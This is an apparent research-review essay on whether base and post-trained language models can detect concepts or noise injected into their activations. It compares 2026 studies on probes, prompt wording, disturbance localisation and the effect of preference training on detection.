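The base model would have a better chance if its prompt contained several completed trials, with real injections on half of them and the correct answer after each. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) did something similar with eight post-trained models. They disturbed the activations on example sentences in one of two ways, labelled each example, and asked which kind of disturbance affected a new sentence. Most of the models improved with more examples.

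A researcher could also train a probe to distinguish injection trials from controls using the base model's activations, and test it on concepts left out of its training. The third option is to train a vector. Macar and colleagues did this with 400 concepts in the post-trained Gemma, and the vector raised detection of 100 other concepts by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. The vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether an injection has occurred. If a vector trained in the base model let it distinguish injection trials from controls similarly well, that information would have to come from the base model itself.

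Macar and colleagues report none of these tests on the base model. They tried seven wordings of the prompt and six dialogue formats on post-trained models, but the base model's results come from a single format with plain labels for user and assistant.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* how much a prompt can matter. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens. By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document on how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%.

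The prompts that worked would have been hard to guess in advance. With a vaguer question about whether any concept seemed salient, accuracy was 68% without a document and 84% with meaningless filler text (chance is 50%). In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

These models were all post-trained, so the results show how misleading a default answer can be, but not what base models contain. Qwen almost always answered no, and its last few layers weakened a signal that was clearer around layers 58 to 62 of 64. The base Gemma had no such bias against answering yes, so a prompt that overcomes this bias might do nothing for it.

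### Base models can say where a disturbance happened

Asking a base model where a disturbance occurred, instead of whether one did, gives more direct evidence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and injected a vector into one of them. Half the vectors stood for concepts and half were random directions. The model had to say which sentence was altered, so a general tendency to say yes couldn't help it. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

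| Where the injection was made | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

So a base model with no post-training can report something about an injection. The layer matters a great deal, so there is reason for caution about the base Gemma's results at layer 37. For concept vectors alone, the model's answers at layer 6 were right 42.8% of the time.

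The experiment also shows that the model had the information before it used it in its answers. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was already 98.3% accurate with injections at layer 0, but the model's answers were still at chance. The model began to use the information later in pretraining.

The probe's success is less impressive than it looks. Even before any training, it could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, because adding a large vector leaves traces in any network of this kind. The vectors were four times as long as a typical activation, and injecting one at layer 0 is much like changing the words themselves. But at layer 6, the probe was also right on 80.2% of trials with random directions, most of which were presumably not in its training data. The base model therefore carries a fairly general sign of where its activations were disturbed, not just a separate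 trace for each concept.

Fornasiere and colleagues put both kinds of question to the same base model, OLMo 3.1 32B. They disturbed its activations by adding random noise or setting some of them to zero. When they disturbed the activations for one of two sentences, the model identified the right sentence almost perfectly. When they showed it a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed its activations, it answered at chance. It answered simple yes-or-no questions about the sentence correctly, so the format wasn't the problem.

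In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning alone made the model answer "yes" more often as the disturbance got stronger. Preference training then made it answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, but didn't make it less sensitive to the disturbance. With concept vectors, Macar and colleagues found no discrimination until after preference training. So the stage at which detection seems to appear depends on the kind of disturbance and on how researchers ask about it.

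### What preference training added

Macar and colleagues also trained OLMo 3.1 32B themselves to learn which part of preference training matters. In each run, they used LoRA and made one pass through 5,000 examples. The preference data were pairs of answers, with one marked as better in each pair.

| Starting model | Further training | Discrimination, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised version | None | −11.5 |
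| Supervised version | Imitating the better answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised version | Preference training | +14.4 |
| Supervised version | Preference training, with "better" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Base model | Preference training | +8.4 |

The negative values may partly reflect how the grader treated incoherent answers. With the same starting model and the same better answers, preference training produced discrimination but imitation didn't. Anyone who had tried only imitation would have concluded that this much training was not enough to produce discrimination.

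The most important result is in the last row, where one short round of preference training gave the base model nearly as much discrimination as the developer's preference-trained version, which scored 9.8 points. The supervised stage is evidently unnecessary.

The preference training included no injections. Its pairs came from the developer's general collection of code, mathematics, science and other subjects. Training the supervised version on pairs about code alone gave 8.3 points of discrimination, and pairs about mathematics alone gave 7.8. A model can't learn from mathematics answers what an injected concept does to its activations, so the base model probably already responded to injections in some usable way, and preference training changed how that response affected its answer.

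Alternatively, preference training might build a general mechanism for noticing that something is wrong, which then also responds to injections. In that case, training would have created the mechanism even though it never included the task of detecting injections. Five thousand pairs is also much more training than the single examples or handfuls of parameters that can bring out some abilities.

The evidence is weaker for Gemma, the model in which Macar and colleagues found the circuit. They preference-trained its base version at three settings. The best setting raised discrimination from −2.7 to +4.6 points, far below the official model's 38.2, and one made it slightly worse. They suggest that Gemma's full post-training included stages or data they couldn't reproduce. They don't report whether any model they trained from a base model uses carriers and gates, so the 8.4 points in OLMo could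 come from a different mechanism.

### Is detection a form of introspection?

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, these models still couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected concept, and neither could the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may notice only that something is unusual, but they don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection.

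Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, are more willing to use the word "introspection", but they argue that models detect an injection without knowing what it contains. When Qwen3 235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Injections also made the model say yes to strange questions of a similar form. In 29% of coherent trials at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so they think some real detection remains.

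This dispute is about what the mechanism does, while a claim of absence is about where it came from. Settling one question wouldn't settle the other, because pretraining and post-training could each produce either genuine introspection or a crude alarm.

The dispute affects what to look for in a base model. If detection depends on a general sense that something doesn't fit, the base model very probably has a related signal, because noticing odd words and sudden changes of subject helps to predict text. If the mechanism has to represent the model's states as its own, finding that signal would not be enough to show that the base model has the mechanism.

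### Absent in what sense?

The claim that base models can't detect injected concepts is well supported for yes-or-no questions. The base versions of Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 3.1 32B both failed to distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one, as did the base models that Lindsey tested. The claim holds only for the prompts, layers and injection strengths used in those experiments, and only for detection, since the base OLMo models can identify where a disturbance happened.

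Base models probably have some representation of a disturbance. OLMo contains a signal of one that a linear probe can read and that the model can use in its answers. Nobody has published the equivalent test for Gemma, and a fair test would need an untrained network as a control.

If post-training added anything, it was most likely the connection from that sign to a "yes" or "no". The base Gemma's answers didn't depend on whether a concept had been injected, and its gates responded weakly or not at all. But the ablations couldn't have revealed an idle circuit, the transcoders came from the other model, and two of the three gates showed a faint version of the pattern. Post-training more likely than not created the connection, but the evidence is far from showing that the base model lacked it.

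The OLMo base model acquired the behaviour to a modest degree without direct teaching, from ordinary preference pairs unrelated to injections. Whether Gemma's base model can do the same is still open, because the 4.6-point effect is small and was the best result from only three settings.
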